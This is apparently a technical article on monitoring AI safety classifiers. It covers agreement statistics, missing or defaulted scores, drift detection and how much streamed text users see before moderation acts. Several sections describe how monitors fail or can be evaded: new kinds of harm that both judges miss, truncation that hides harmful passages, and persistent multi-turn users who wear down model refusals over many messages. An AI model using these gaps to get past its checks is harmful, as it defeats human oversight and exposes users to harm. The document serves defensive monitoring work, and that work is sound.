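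p_o = 0.68h + 0.9608(1 − h)

When the share of harmful turns, h, rises from 1% to 20%, raw agreement falls from 95.8% to 90.5%, even though neither judge has changed. It falls because the judges disagree more often on harmful turns than on harmless ones.

Cohen's kappa, however, rises from about 0.22 to 0.67. Each judge flags 2.8% of turns at first and 17.6% afterwards, which lowers chance agreement from 94.6% to 71.0%. An operator would therefore conclude that the judges were drifting apart if they watched raw agreement, but converging if they watched kappa.

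The starting value is low because, with 1% harmful traffic, the judges disagree on about 420 of every 10,000 turns and both flag only 68. Of the turns they disagree on, 388 are harmless ones that one judge flagged by mistake. With 20% harmful traffic, both judges flag 1,283 of every 10,000 turns.

Kappa is most sensitive to the rate of harmful requests when that rate is low, as it usually is in live traffic. An increase from 1% to 2% is enough to raise kappa from 0.22 to 0.35. A news story that briefly doubles the number of harmful requests could therefore change kappa more than a real fault in either model would.

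### When both judges start to miss the same harm

Now suppose the harmful share stays at 20%, but a new kind of harmful request replaces half of the old kind. Neither judge recognises the new kind, so each flags it 2% of the time, the same rate as for harmless text.

| Per 10,000 turns | 1% harmful | 20% harmful | 20% harmful, half of it new to both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both | 68 | 1,283 | 644 |
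| Flagged by one | 420 | 954 | 673 |
| Passed by both | 9,512 | 7,763 | 8,684 |
| Raw agreement | 95.8% | 90.5% | 93.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Harmful turns that both pass | 4 | 80 | 1,000 |

From the middle column to the last, raw agreement rises by almost three points and both judges flag less. The operator would see exactly the same first five rows in the last column if the traffic had really become safer, with the harmful share falling from 20% to 10%. Both judges would then pass about 40 harmful turns, instead of the 1,000 they pass here. The operator cannot distinguish the two situations using any measure of agreement computed from the verdicts.

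An operator could also cause this kind of false agreement by retraining the classifier on labels from the primary model. The classifier would learn some of the primary model's mistakes, and agreement would rise.

### Causes and the patterns they leave

The patterns in this table follow from how scores and verdicts arise. They are clues more than proof, since two causes can occur together.

| Cause | Typical pattern |
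|---|---|
| A new mix of requests | Both judges' flag rates move together. Agreement within each topic stays about the same, unless one judge handles the new requests badly. |
| A changed primary model | A sudden step on the release date. The model's ratings change even for old exchanges. |
| A classifier misled by long context | Agreement depends on the turn number. The score for a turn changes when the classifier reads it without the earlier turns. |
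| A changed threshold | A sudden step, with nearly all the new disagreements in one direction. The scores themselves stay the same. |
| A changed policy | A sudden step in the categories that the new wording affects. |
| Missing scores recorded as a default | Many identical scores, often exactly 0 or 1, perhaps bunched in long inputs or busy hours. |
| Harm that both judges miss | Both flag less and agree more, as if the traffic had become safer. |

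A change in agreement that follows a new primary model is harder to diagnose than the table suggests, because the new model changes both the text the classifier checks and the primary model's own rating of that text. If the new version answers requests that the old one refused, the classifier will flag more answers even though the classifier itself hasn't changed. The operator may then wrongly conclude that the classifier has become too strict.

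Long context can make a classifier flag harmless replies or miss harmful ones. A hostile forty-turn history about a neighbour's barking dog may make a harmless reply look suspicious. A long history can also reduce the effect of one harmful sentence on the classifier's score, or push that sentence past the length limit so that the classifier never reads it.

### Persistent users and 101-message conversations

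The longest conversations in the available evidence come from *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026). Salmani and Lewis tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4 labelled every message as safe or unsafe, so the classifier stayed the same throughout.

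Depth in this study counts messages from both sides, so depth 101 is the assistant's 51st answer. Salmani and Lewis generated two alternatives at every step up to depth 11 and scored every answer in the resulting tree, repeating this with ten random seeds. The tree would have grown too large beyond that depth, so they sampled 2,500 single conversations for each model and request. The table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard labelled safe.

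| Model | Request | First answer | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The safe share falls by an average of 47 points by depth 11 and by another 19 points over the next 90 messages. A test that stops after five or six exchanges would therefore catch most of the decline but underestimate its size.

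If a log treated every answered request as a "safe" verdict from the primary model, agreement would have fallen steeply during these conversations, even though no model's weights changed. The share of answers counted as disagreements would have risen from at most 15% at the first answer to between 56% and 85% by depth 101. Salmani and Lewis didn't ask the models to rate their own answers, and such ratings, made in a fresh context, might have shown something different.

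The user's messages showed the opposite trend. Llama Guard labelled many of them unsafe at first, but after depth 30 to 40 it labelled about half or more safe for much of the rest of the conversation, while the assistant's answers kept getting worse. Monitoring only the user's messages would have made the conversation look as if it were becoming safer. Earlier concessions may stay in the history and encourage further ones, or late requests may depend on context and look harmless on their own. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

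The study also can't rule out that the judge, Llama Guard, was reacting to the conversation history. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that a classifier that reads the full conversation might call a mild late answer unsafe because of the hostile messages before it. They describe comparing full-context scores with single-turn scores as an initial check, but they report no results from it. Without those results or human labels, an unknown part of the decline may be due to how Llama Guard scores long conversations. It would be surprising if all of it were, since the same pattern appeared with all three models and both requests, but using the same judge throughout could also produce that pattern. Two requests are also too few to show how common such declines are.

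### Divergence that levels off

Longer conversations don't always push two models further apart. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compared several open models with GPT-4.1, which served as a reference. At each turn, both models read the same conversation, and the researchers measured how far apart their predictions for the next words were:

D_t = KL(q_t ‖ p_t)

Here q_t is the tested model's probability distribution over possible next tokens, p_t is the reference model's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

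In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage under fixed rules, such as using exactly three bullet points and an academic tone, while the user made conflicting demands over eight turns. In the other, models played customers of a shop or an airline. In both tasks, divergence fluctuated around a fairly steady level instead of growing. Reminding the models of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence in the customer task by 6% to 12%.

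Dongre and colleagues explain the steady level by a force that pulls the models back together. They fitted the change from one turn to the next as

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + bD_t

and took a negative b as evidence of that force, with the level settling at −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B in the rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a level of 20.4. Reminders lowered it to 17.6, but for Llama 3.1 70B they raised it slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7.

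The evidence for a restoring force is weak because random scatter around a constant level also gives a negative b, as an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. If the scatter were independent, b would be −1 and the fit would explain half of the variation. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, b was −1.05 and the fit explained 49%. The data support the claim that divergence didn't grow over these short runs, but they can be explained without a restoring force.

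Steady divergence doesn't show that behaviour stayed the same either. Both models read the same history, so a persistent user could have moved both in the same direction without changing the distance between them. The same is true of steady agreement between a primary model and a classifier. The tasks in this study involved no harmful requests, and the longest runs had about ten turns, so the results don't contradict those of Salmani and Lewis. But the results do show that an operator can't assume disagreement will grow with every turn.

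### Scoring the session as a whole

If harm builds up gradually, an operator can score the whole session as well as each turn. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, combined three signals of change. One measures how far the topic has moved from the user's opening request. Another adds up the sensitive details that the model has revealed about people and organisations. The last is the trend in refusals over recent turns, which rises when the model refuses less often. After scaling each signal to run from 0 to 1, they computed

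risk = 0.35 × topic change + 0.45 × details revealed + 0.20 × decline in refusals

This formula barely separated harmful sessions from harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.60 on 240 test sessions of eight user turns each. At a threshold that caught 90% of harmful sessions in the validation data, it flagged 67% of harmless test sessions. Sessions about personal details were part of the problem. The harmless versions discussed famous historical figures and mentioned many real names and places, so they scored as more revealing than the harmful ones.

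A small neural network trained to combine these signals with a few others, such as answer length, reached an AUROC of 0.99. Much of that performance depended on familiar wording, and the network's AUROC fell to 0.83 when Mishra and colleagues had a language model rephrase the templates behind the sessions. A version trained to ignore the type of threat scored 0.92 on both the original and rephrased sessions. Neither version worked reliably on types of threat missing from its training data.

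On conversations written by people, the first network was still good at ranking harmful sessions above harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.92. But at the threshold chosen on synthetic sessions, it caught only 21% of the harmful ones. Good ranking on new traffic therefore doesn't mean an old threshold still works. The harmful and harmless conversations in this test also came from different collections, so differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart.

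The same change in traffic affected two existing classifiers very differently. When the sessions changed from synthetic to human-written, the AUROC of the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 fell from 0.996 to 0.695, while that of a small Qwen3Guard stayed above 0.99. Agreement between a primary model and one of these classifiers could therefore have seemed to collapse or hold after the change, depending on which classifier was used.

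A simpler way to detect a changing conversation is to keep two running averages of its topic, one that adapts quickly and one that adapts slowly, and raise an alert when they diverge. In *HoloAegis*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers based on this idea on 496 conversations. The best reached an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.68 for the best simpler method, but the uncertainty intervals overlapped. Harmless conversations often change subject too, so such an alert seems more useful for choosing which sessions to review than for stopping sessions.

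### Watching the classifier's scores

Over weeks of traffic, an operator rarely has enough labels to notice quickly that a classifier has become less accurate. The scores themselves are available at once. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares recent scores with a stored reference. It keeps the last 100 or 200 scores in a sliding window and computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

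D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 95% of the reference scores are below 0.1 but only 70% of recent ones are, D is at least 0.25. Leong set the alarm level by running the monitor on 50 streams in which nothing changed and choosing a level that few of them exceeded.

The main experiment covered four classifiers, five kinds of changed input, two window sizes and 20 random seeds, for a total of 800 runs. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 changed ones. In 86.8% of runs, the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change set off no alarm. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. Every changed stream eventually set off an alarm, so every failure was an alarm that came before the change or in a stream without one.

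These results are for a drastic change from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so the monitor was largely detecting a jump in the base rate of harmful prompts. Leong states that the test doesn't measure loss of accuracy. In a simulation with one classifier, changed prompts had to make up about 20% of traffic before the monitor detected them at least 80% of the time. A method that adds up small deviations over time could detect them at 4% of traffic, but needed around 930 prompts to do so.

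Detection times also varied by classifier. For prompts rewritten in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore, detection took an average of 94 prompts with Llama Guard 3 and 32 with a small classifier based on DeBERTa. An operator comparing two classifiers could see one set of scores move well before the other, and agreement would change in the meantime.

Ordinary variety in harmless traffic can also set off the alarm. Leong combined general questions, code, creative writing and multi-turn chats, then removed prompts that the DeBERTa classifier had scored as unsafe. The false alarm rate still rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm level on a representative sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Creative writing was the main cause of the problem. The classifier had scored 62% of those prompts as unsafe, and even the remaining ones had an unusual pattern of scores.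 This test used only one classifier.

A monitor like this can't find the new kind of harm in the worked example. Both judges score it like harmless text, so if the new requests replace familiar harmful ones, the scores shift toward harmless, which is the change an operator hopes to see. An alarm indicates that something has changed, but the classifier may have stopped working even if there is no alarm.

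Leong also tested disagreement between two classifiers as a warning sign. Disagreement flagged 76% of a set of harmful inputs that the first classifier had passed, but only 2% in a test where both classifiers judged the content harmful.

### Scores that never arrived

Sometimes agreement changes because a classifier stopped returning scores and the software filled in the missing ones. Reasoning models used as safety classifiers are prone to this because they write hidden reasoning before their answer. If the operator caps the number of tokens to save money, the model can reach the cap while still reasoning and never write a score.

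Leong asked three such models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate 100 prompts each. With a limit of 16 tokens, none returned a valid score. With 500 tokens, they returned valid scores for 99 or 100 of the prompts and separated harmful from harmless ones perfectly, so the token limit alone had caused the failures. In an earlier screening, Leong's software had recorded empty answers as 1.0, the most unsafe score, which made several models appear to rate everything as dangerous.

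The opposite default is harder to notice. In the earlier example with two judges and traffic that is 1% harmful, the software might lose some of the classifier's scores at random.

| Classifier scores lost | Recorded as | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.8% | 0.22 |
| 5% | Unsafe | 91.1% | 0.11 |
| 5% | Safe | 95.9% | 0.22 |
| 50% | Safe | 96.5% | 0.15 |

Recording a missing score as unsafe visibly lowers raw agreement, but recording it as safe raises agreement, because the other judge also passes most turns. In the last row, raw agreement has risen even though the classifier's recall has fallen from 80% to 40%.

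Missing scores may not be random. o3 gave valid scores to half of the harmless prompts at a limit of about 46 tokens, but needed a limit of about 117 to do the same for the harmful ones. At 80 tokens, it scored only 13% of the harmful prompts, while the fitted curve for harmless prompts implies that it would score nearly all of them. The harmful prompts were also longer and contained unusual text, so their harmful content may not have caused the difference. Whatever the cause, software that treats an empty answer as safe would mark most of these harmful prompts as safe at the 80-token limit.

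A classifier can also return a valid score when part of its input is missing. In part of Leong's main experiment, the software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters. This removed the harmful passage from 200 of 300 long examples, so the classifiers scored only the harmless text that remained. In a chat product, a fixed limit like this would remove more of the conversation as it grew, and the resulting disagreement would look like an effect of long context.

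### Finding the cause

None of these studies follows a primary model's self-assessment and a separate classifier's verdict together over time. Salmani and Lewis track one classifier's labels, Dongre and colleagues track two models' word predictions, and Leong tracks classifier scores. Mishra and colleagues come closest, comparing their keyword-based measure of declining refusals with Llama Guard 3's verdicts on 200 excerpts. Raw agreement was 11.5% and kappa was 0.00. For both figures to be that low, one measure must have flagged nearly everything and the other almost nothing. This comparison covers only one moment and is better evidence about the keyword measure than about any model's judgement. The procedure below therefore combines tested parts with reasoning, and none of these studies tested it as a whole.

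The easiest check is for missing scores. The operator should count how many scoring requests failed, returned nothing or hit a length limit, and compare the rates for short and long inputs. The log needs a separate value for "no score", so that nobody later mistakes a default value for a real score. If agreement returns to its old level when the operator excludes the turns with missing scores, the software is the likely cause of the change. This isn't proof, because those turns may have been harder to classify.

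Next, both judges should rescore a fixed reference set of a few hundred stored exchanges that people have labeled, covering the main topics and both short and long conversations. The primary model should rate the stored answers in a fresh conversation, using the same instructions as before. If a judge's verdicts on this set change, the judge or its instructions must have changed, since the text hasn't. Comparing the new scores with the stored ones shows whether only the threshold moved. Some judges give unstable scores near the threshold, so it helps to run each judge several times to measure how much its scores vary when nothing has changed.

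If the verdicts on the reference set stay the same, a change in traffic becomes a more likely explanation. But the set can't contain a kind of harm that nobody had seen when the operator built it. The operator needs to add new examples from time to time and keep the original ones separate so that old and new results remain comparable. Leong similarly recommends a rolling reference for long-running monitors. A reference that only rolls forward, though, can absorb a slow decline until the decline looks normal.

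When the operator has replaced either the primary model or the classifier, holding the other constant separates their effects. For example, both versions of the primary model can answer the same thousand requests. If the same classifier flags 2% of the old version's answers and 5% of the new one's, the primary model's behaviour has changed. Having both versions rate the same stored answers shows whether its judgement has changed too. Two versions of the classifier can be compared in the same way. These comparisons require access to the old version, or at least to its saved outputs, so the operator needs to prepare before the update.

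Dividing the traffic by topic and turn number shows whether a change in the mix of traffic explains the change in agreement. The operator computes agreement within each group, then averages the groups using their shares from the earlier period. If this average matches the earlier agreement rate, the groups have changed size and the judges behave as before within each one. If agreement has fallen mainly in late turns, the classifier should score a sample of those turns both alone and with the full conversation. If the scores differ, the conversation history affects them. People who have read the whole conversation then have to decide whether that effect is wrong, because some requests are harmful only in context.

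Finally, people need to label a random sample of the turns that both judges passed, as well as turns on which they disagreed. In the example with a new kind of harm, about 12% of the jointly passed turns are harmful, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly include some of them. If the harmful share had halved instead, the same sample would probably contain no harmful turns. Leong also recommends human review of a sample of inputs that the second classifier scores as safe, because disagreement is an unreliable guide for those inputs.

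The sample has to be much larger when harm is rare. If 1% of traffic is harmful and half of that is new to both judges, only about one in 190 turns that both judges pass is harmful. Reviewers would need to read close to 600 of these turns for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful turn.

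## When streamed text is checked and when the user sees it

A classifier can correctly flag a streamed answer only after the user has seen harmful text. How much the user sees before the stream stops depends on when the classifier checks the text and whether the software waits for the result before showing it.

### One answer, four arrangements

Suppose the primary model answers the question about the neighbour's dog in 600 tokens, at 60 tokens a second. The first 300 tokens are advice to talk to the neighbour, and the rest are instructions for sedating the dog. The classifier takes 0.2 seconds per check and flags the answer at the first check that includes any of the instructions.

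The product could check the full answer before showing any of it. The user then waits 10.2 seconds and sees either the whole answer or a refusal. The classifier has the full answer as context, but if it blocks the answer, the operator still pays to generate 300 harmful tokens.

The product could instead show every token immediately and retract the text if the classifier flags it. The user doesn't wait. If the classifier receives the text in chunks of 128 tokens, the instructions begin 44 tokens into the third chunk. That chunk fills after 6.4 seconds and the verdict arrives at 6.6 seconds, when the screen already shows 96 tokens of instructions.

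To avoid this, the software can hold each chunk until the classifier clears it, pausing the primary model during the check. The first text appears after about 2.3 seconds and the rest arrives in blocks. The user sees the two harmless chunks but not the third. A harmless answer of the same length would take 11 seconds, including one second for the five checks.

Most of that extra second disappears if the primary model writes the next chunk while the classifier checks the previous one. The first text still takes 2.3 seconds to appear, but only the final check adds to the total time, because the model has nothing left to generate while that check runs.

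| Arrangement | First text appears | Harmless answer complete | Harmful tokens shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the full answer, then show it | 10.2 s | 10.2 s | 0 |
| Show text first, retract it later | at once | 10.0 s | 96 |
| Hold each chunk, pause during checks | 2.3 s | 11.0 s | 0 |
| Hold each chunk, keep generating during checks | 2.3 s | 10.2 s | 0 |

Holding chunks protects the user only from text that the classifier flags. If the classifier clears the third chunk because the instructions have barely started, then flags the fourth, the user has already received 84 harmful tokens.

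### Three parts of the delay

When a product shows text first, the detection delay has three parts. The chunk has to fill, the classifier has to run, and the software has to stop the stream. If harm is equally likely to begin anywhere in a chunk of c tokens, and the primary model writes v tokens a second, then

average exposure = c/2 + v × (checking time + stopping time)

maximum exposure = c + v × (checking time + stopping time)

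With 128-token chunks, 0.2-second checks and an instant stop, the average is 64 + 12 = 76 tokens and the maximum is 140. With 32-token chunks, the average is 16 + 12 = 28 and the maximum is 44. In practice, stopping takes time because the verdict has to reach the server that sends the text, and text already sent still arrives. Each tenth of a second of delay adds 6 tokens.

Smaller chunks take more computation to check. The 600-token answer needs 5 checks with 128-token chunks and 19 with 32-token chunks. If the classifier rereads the answer from the start each time, it processes about 1,900 tokens with the larger chunks and 6,100 with the smaller ones. Smaller chunks also make the classifier judge text that is less complete, which can make it less accurate. If chunks are shorter than 12 tokens, a new one fills before the previous check ends, so the operator has to run checks in parallel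 or let them queue.

*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks every token before releasing it, so the user doesn't have to wait for a whole chunk. Checking this often is practical because the classifier reads the primary model's activations.

Checking time matters more when the primary model is faster. At 300 tokens a second, a 0.2-second check lets 60 tokens through, no matter how small the chunks are.

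The number of tokens a user sees is also a crude measure of harm. The name of a sedative and a dose might take ten tokens, so cutting the average exposure from 76 tokens to 28 might not protect the dog's owner. Shorter exposure helps more when the harm builds up over a long passage, as in a detailed plan.

### SentGuard's one-sentence lag

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that checks one sentence while the primary model writes the next. A hidden buffer collects tokens until a sentence ends, and the classifier then reads the request and the answer so far. The user sees only sentences that the classifier has cleared, so the displayed text stays about one sentence behind the model.

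The "sentences" are short because the software ends one at every comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, so "Sure, I can help with that." counts as two. The software has no special rule for numbers, so a decimal point ends one too. The average "sentence" is about 10 tokens long. At 60 tokens a second, the first text would reach the screen after about 0.2 seconds instead of 2.3.

Yu and colleagues estimated the added delay by replaying test answers as simulated streams. The average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the primary model for every check therefore adds 16 × 36 = 576 ms. When the checks run in parallel with generation, the added delay is

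(M − 1) × max(0, D − g) + D

where M is the number of chunks, D is the time for one check and g is the time the primary model needs to write one chunk. At 160 tokens a second, a 10-token chunk takes 62.5 ms, so every check except the last finishes before the next chunk is ready. Only the last one adds any delay, which is 36 ms. At 320 tokens a second the primary model writes a chunk in about 31 ms and the classifier falls slightly behind each time. Yu and colleagues report 102.5 ms for that speed, although their formula gives about 107.

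The formula uses an average chunk length, but real chunks vary. At 160 tokens a second, a two-token chunk would take 12.5 ms to write, less than the 36 ms allowed for checking it, so the text would stall briefly after short phrases and catch up during long ones. The added delay also excludes the wait for the first chunk to fill, and a busy server might need more than 36 ms per check.

The classifier is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, further trained on about 60,000 full and partial conversations. It outputs "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", and "uncertain" counted as unsafe in the streaming tests. Yu and colleagues compared it with seven other models on five test sets, feeding each model the answers one chunk at a time. The table shows results averaged over the five sets. A safe answer counts as flagged if the classifier flags it at any point.

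| Classifier | Unsafe answers caught within 2 chunks | Within 6 chunks | Safe answers flagged | F1, full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard (4B) | 90.5% | 97.4% | 7.4% | 88.7 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 80.1% | 91.1% | 22.3% | 88.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B) | 77.9% | 92.6% | 18.5% | 88.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 73.7% | 83.9% | 22.9% | 81.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8B) | 69.6% | 88.0% | 9.3% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.3% | 90.5% | 17.8% | 86.1 |
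| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 58.1% | 79.2% | 11.5% | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.6% | 78.4% | 9.0% | 78.7 |

SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two chunks and flagged 7.41% of safe ones. On full answers it is only slightly better than Qwen3Guard-Gen and WildGuard, so nearly all of its advantage is in catching unsafe answers earlier. GPT-5.5, a general model that Yu and colleagues prompted to classify answers, needed six chunks to catch as many unsafe answers as SentGuard caught in two. Most of the early gain seems to come from training on partial answers. On WildGuardTest, one of the five test sets, a version trained only on full answers caught 61% within two chunks, compared with 89% for the final version.

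Yu and colleagues built one of the five sets, StreamSafe, from the same sources as SentGuard's training data. Some of the other classifiers did very badly on it, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59% of its safe answers. On the remaining four sets, SentGuard still caught the most within two chunks, at 90.7%, and flagged 8.1% of safe answers. WildGuard caught 84.7% but flagged 16.6% of safe answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the version that scores every token, caught 77.8% and flagged 8.5%. Without StreamSafe, SentGuard therefore keeps its lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream in early detection but loses most of its lead in false alarms.

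The "two chunks" are counted from the start of the answer, not from where the harm begins. Two chunks are about 20 tokens, so most unsafe answers in these test sets must be recognizable almost immediately, perhaps because a harmful request followed by an opening that agrees to it is already strong evidence. On average, SentGuard read between 5% and 27% of an unsafe answer before flagging it, depending on the test set. These results don't show how quickly it would flag an answer that turns harmful after 300 harmless tokens.

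### Settings in deployed products

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to AI applications, lets the operator choose the chunk size and whether to show text before or after checking it. By default, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, it uses chunks of 200 tokens and shows the text before checking it. Each check also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so the second check covers tokens 151 to 400, while the second chunk shown to the user contains tokens 201 to 400. If the operator turns off the stream_first option, the software holds each chunk until it passes the check.

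The same page gives two other example configurations. The table shows calculated results for all three at 60 tokens a second and 0.2 seconds per check. It assumes that in stream-first mode the user gets each token as soon as the model generates it, as NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* describes.

| Configuration | Chunk size | Order | First text appears | Exposure, average (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
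| Default | 200 | Show first | at once | 112 (212) tokens |
| Low latency | 50 | Show first | at once | 37 (62) tokens |
| Safety first | 300 | Hold | 5.2 s | 0 if flagged |

According to *Stream Smarter and Safer*, chunks of 200 to 256 tokens give the checks better context, while 128-token chunks reduce latency but may miss violations that cross a chunk boundary. When the product shows text before checking it, smaller chunks reduce the user's exposure to unchecked text but don't make the text appear sooner. They also require more checks, each with less context.

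Streaming can greatly reduce the wait for the first token. NVIDIA timed 20 requests to GPT-4o for *Working with Streaming Output*. The first token arrived after 0.55 seconds on average with the default streaming settings and after 3.68 seconds without streaming. The test didn't include streaming with held chunks, where the delay would probably fall between the two.

By default, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service fills a buffer with text, checks it, and releases it if it passes. The alternative, which Microsoft's *Content filtering* calls the Asynchronous Filter, sends each token immediately and checks in the background. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violating text. In English that is roughly 250 tokens, or 4 seconds at the speed in the example. In a sample log on the page, a user asks for the lyrics of a famous song, the service streams them, and the signal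 that stops the stream covers nearly 1,000 characters that the user has already received.

Microsoft (2023) initially limited the option to approved customers because users might see harmful passages. It has since opened the option to all customers. Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends the option for uses like internal development tools and creative writing assistants, and the default for uses like customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

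Other large providers offer much the same choice. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds chunks until the scan is complete and an asynchronous mode that sends them immediately and blocks later chunks after a violation. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, Model Armor began checking streamed text in a preview announced in May 2026. Google Cloud lists a buffered mode and a real-time mode. OpenAI's Guardrails library doesn't stream by default, so every check finishes before the user sees anything. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that with streaming on, violating text may appear briefly before a check catches it.

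Portkey, a gateway between applications and AI models, documents a setup that forwards the whole stream, checks the full answer afterwards, and sends the verdict as an extra chunk at the end. In the dog example, the user would receive all 300 tokens of instructions before the application received the verdict.

None of these providers publishes how much harmful text users see under each setting. An operator can estimate this by logging when it sent each piece of text and when the classifier returned a verdict on it.

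Holding text back doesn't guarantee that it was checked. If Microsoft's filter is down or can't finish in time, the service completes the answer without filtering it and reports an error in the result. An application that ignores the error will treat unchecked text as cleared.

### Exact rules for narrow patterns

Some rules concern only the characters in the text, such as "block any answer that contains both of these words". For these rules, the software can guarantee that it never releases the chunk that completes a match. Frost (2026) proved this in *Withholding the Completing Chunk* for rules that apply once two text patterns have both appeared somewhere in the answer.

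The safe but slow method is to add each new chunk to the answer so far, search the whole text again, and release the chunk only if no rule applies. Frost's monitor reaches the same decisions by reading each character once and recording how much of each pattern has matched so far.

The main difficulty in checking streamed text is that text can look complete at the end of a chunk when it isn't. For example, a rule might block answers that contain both "color" and "shape" as whole words, and an answer might arrive in four chunks: "color", "s ", "color " and "shape". The first chunk looks like the whole word "color", but the second turns it into "colors".

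1. After the first chunk, "color" matches for the moment, because nothing follows it yet.
2. The second chunk turns the word into "colors", so the match lapses.
3. The third chunk contains "color" followed by a space, which settles the first half of the rule.
4. The fourth chunk completes the pair, and the monitor withholds it.

The proof goes character by character. If the monitor's saved progress matches a fresh search before it reads a character, the two still match afterward, so both methods give the same result for every rule at the end of every chunk. Saving progress also catches patterns that software can miss when it rereads only a fixed overlap, such as the 50-token default in NeMo Guardrails, and the pattern starts in one chunk but ends much more than 50 tokens later.

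Frost tested the two production versions of the monitor, in Python and TypeScript, on 101,653 combinations of text and chunking. Both versions gave the same results as the full search every time. For 16,384 characters in 64-character chunks, the Python monitor took 30 ms and repeated searching took 97 ms. With 512-character chunks, the monitor took 29 ms and repeated searching took only 12 ms, because larger chunks required fewer searches.

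The guarantee is only that the monitor gives the same verdict as a full search made at the same cut points. Different cut points can still change the verdict. For example, a chunk that ends in "shape" triggers the rule, even if the next chunk would have begun with an "s". The monitor also withholds only the chunk that completes a match. If a rule blocks 16-digit card numbers and the text arrives four digits at a time, the user sees the first twelve digits.

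It also can't extend to a classifier that judges meaning. Software can determine at any point whether two words have appeared in a text, but there is no such test for whether an answer helps someone drug a neighbour's dog. The next sentence can change the judgment, for instance by showing that "crush one tablet into wet food" was an example of what never to do. Even if software reproduced a classifier's verdicts exactly, however the text was split into chunks, those verdicts could still be wrong. Exact rules also miss harmful text that is worded differently, and Frost makes no claim about what share they catch.

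Such rules are still useful alongside a classifier because they need little enough compute to run constantly. Cisco's DefenseClaw software uses text patterns alone for mid-stream checks. It holds the first 1,024 bytes of an answer, then scans again each time the text has grown by at least 500 characters, without calling its language-model judge for each chunk.

### What retraction can undo

Retraction can work better than one would expect from the exposure figures, because people read more slowly than models write. A person reads perhaps four or five words a second, while a model generating 60 tokens a second writes about 45. In the dog example, the software retracts the text after 6.6 seconds. Someone reading from the top would have read about 30 words by then, and the instructions start at around word 225. A user who skips to the end might still see them.

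This only works if the application removes the text. NVIDIA and Microsoft can send an error or end the stream, but they leave it to the developer to remove what the user has already seen. Microsoft's asynchronous mode reports which characters each result covers and how far checking has progressed, so an application can remove a specific passage or mark unchecked text.

Clearing the screen doesn't help if the user has already copied the text or taken a screenshot, or if the application has passed the text to other software, which may have read it aloud, saved it to a file or run it as code. For applications that pass text on like this, the only real protection is to hold it until it has been checked. AWS doesn't offer masking of sensitive information in asynchronous mode, presumably because masking has to change the text before it is released. Microsoft warns that its commitment to defend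 customers against copyright claims may not cover text that the filter flags after release.

When a classifier stops an answer midway, the partial text should be cleared from the conversation history as well as the screen. For Claude, the API ends the stream with a refusal code, and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rewrite the refused turn before continuing. Otherwise the partial answer would stay in the primary model's context for the next turn. Salmani and Lewis suggested that earlier concessions in a conversation may encourage further ones, so keeping it could make the next answer worse.

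Retraction also makes false alarms more noticeable. The user watches a harmless answer disappear while reading it, whereas software that checks the full answer first would show only an unnecessary refusal. At SentGuard's average false-alarm rate, about one safe answer in 13 would be retracted, although its test sets contain far more borderline material than ordinary traffic does.

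## Judging an answer before it is finished

A classifier that checks streamed text has to judge an answer before it is complete. Most safety classifiers were trained on complete answers, and their scores for partial ones are less reliable.

### What goes wrong on prefixes

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured the gap by training four models on complete answers and testing each one in two ways. In the first test, the model read the whole answer once. In the second, it reread the partial answer after each new token, and the answer counted as harmful once the model had flagged a set number of these partial answers, between 1 and 10. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers.

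| Model | Macro F1, complete answers | Macro F1, prefixes | Harmless answers flagged, complete | Harmless answers flagged, prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (0.4B) | 96.4 | 93.2 | 3% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 95.7 | 88.8 | 3% | 12% |
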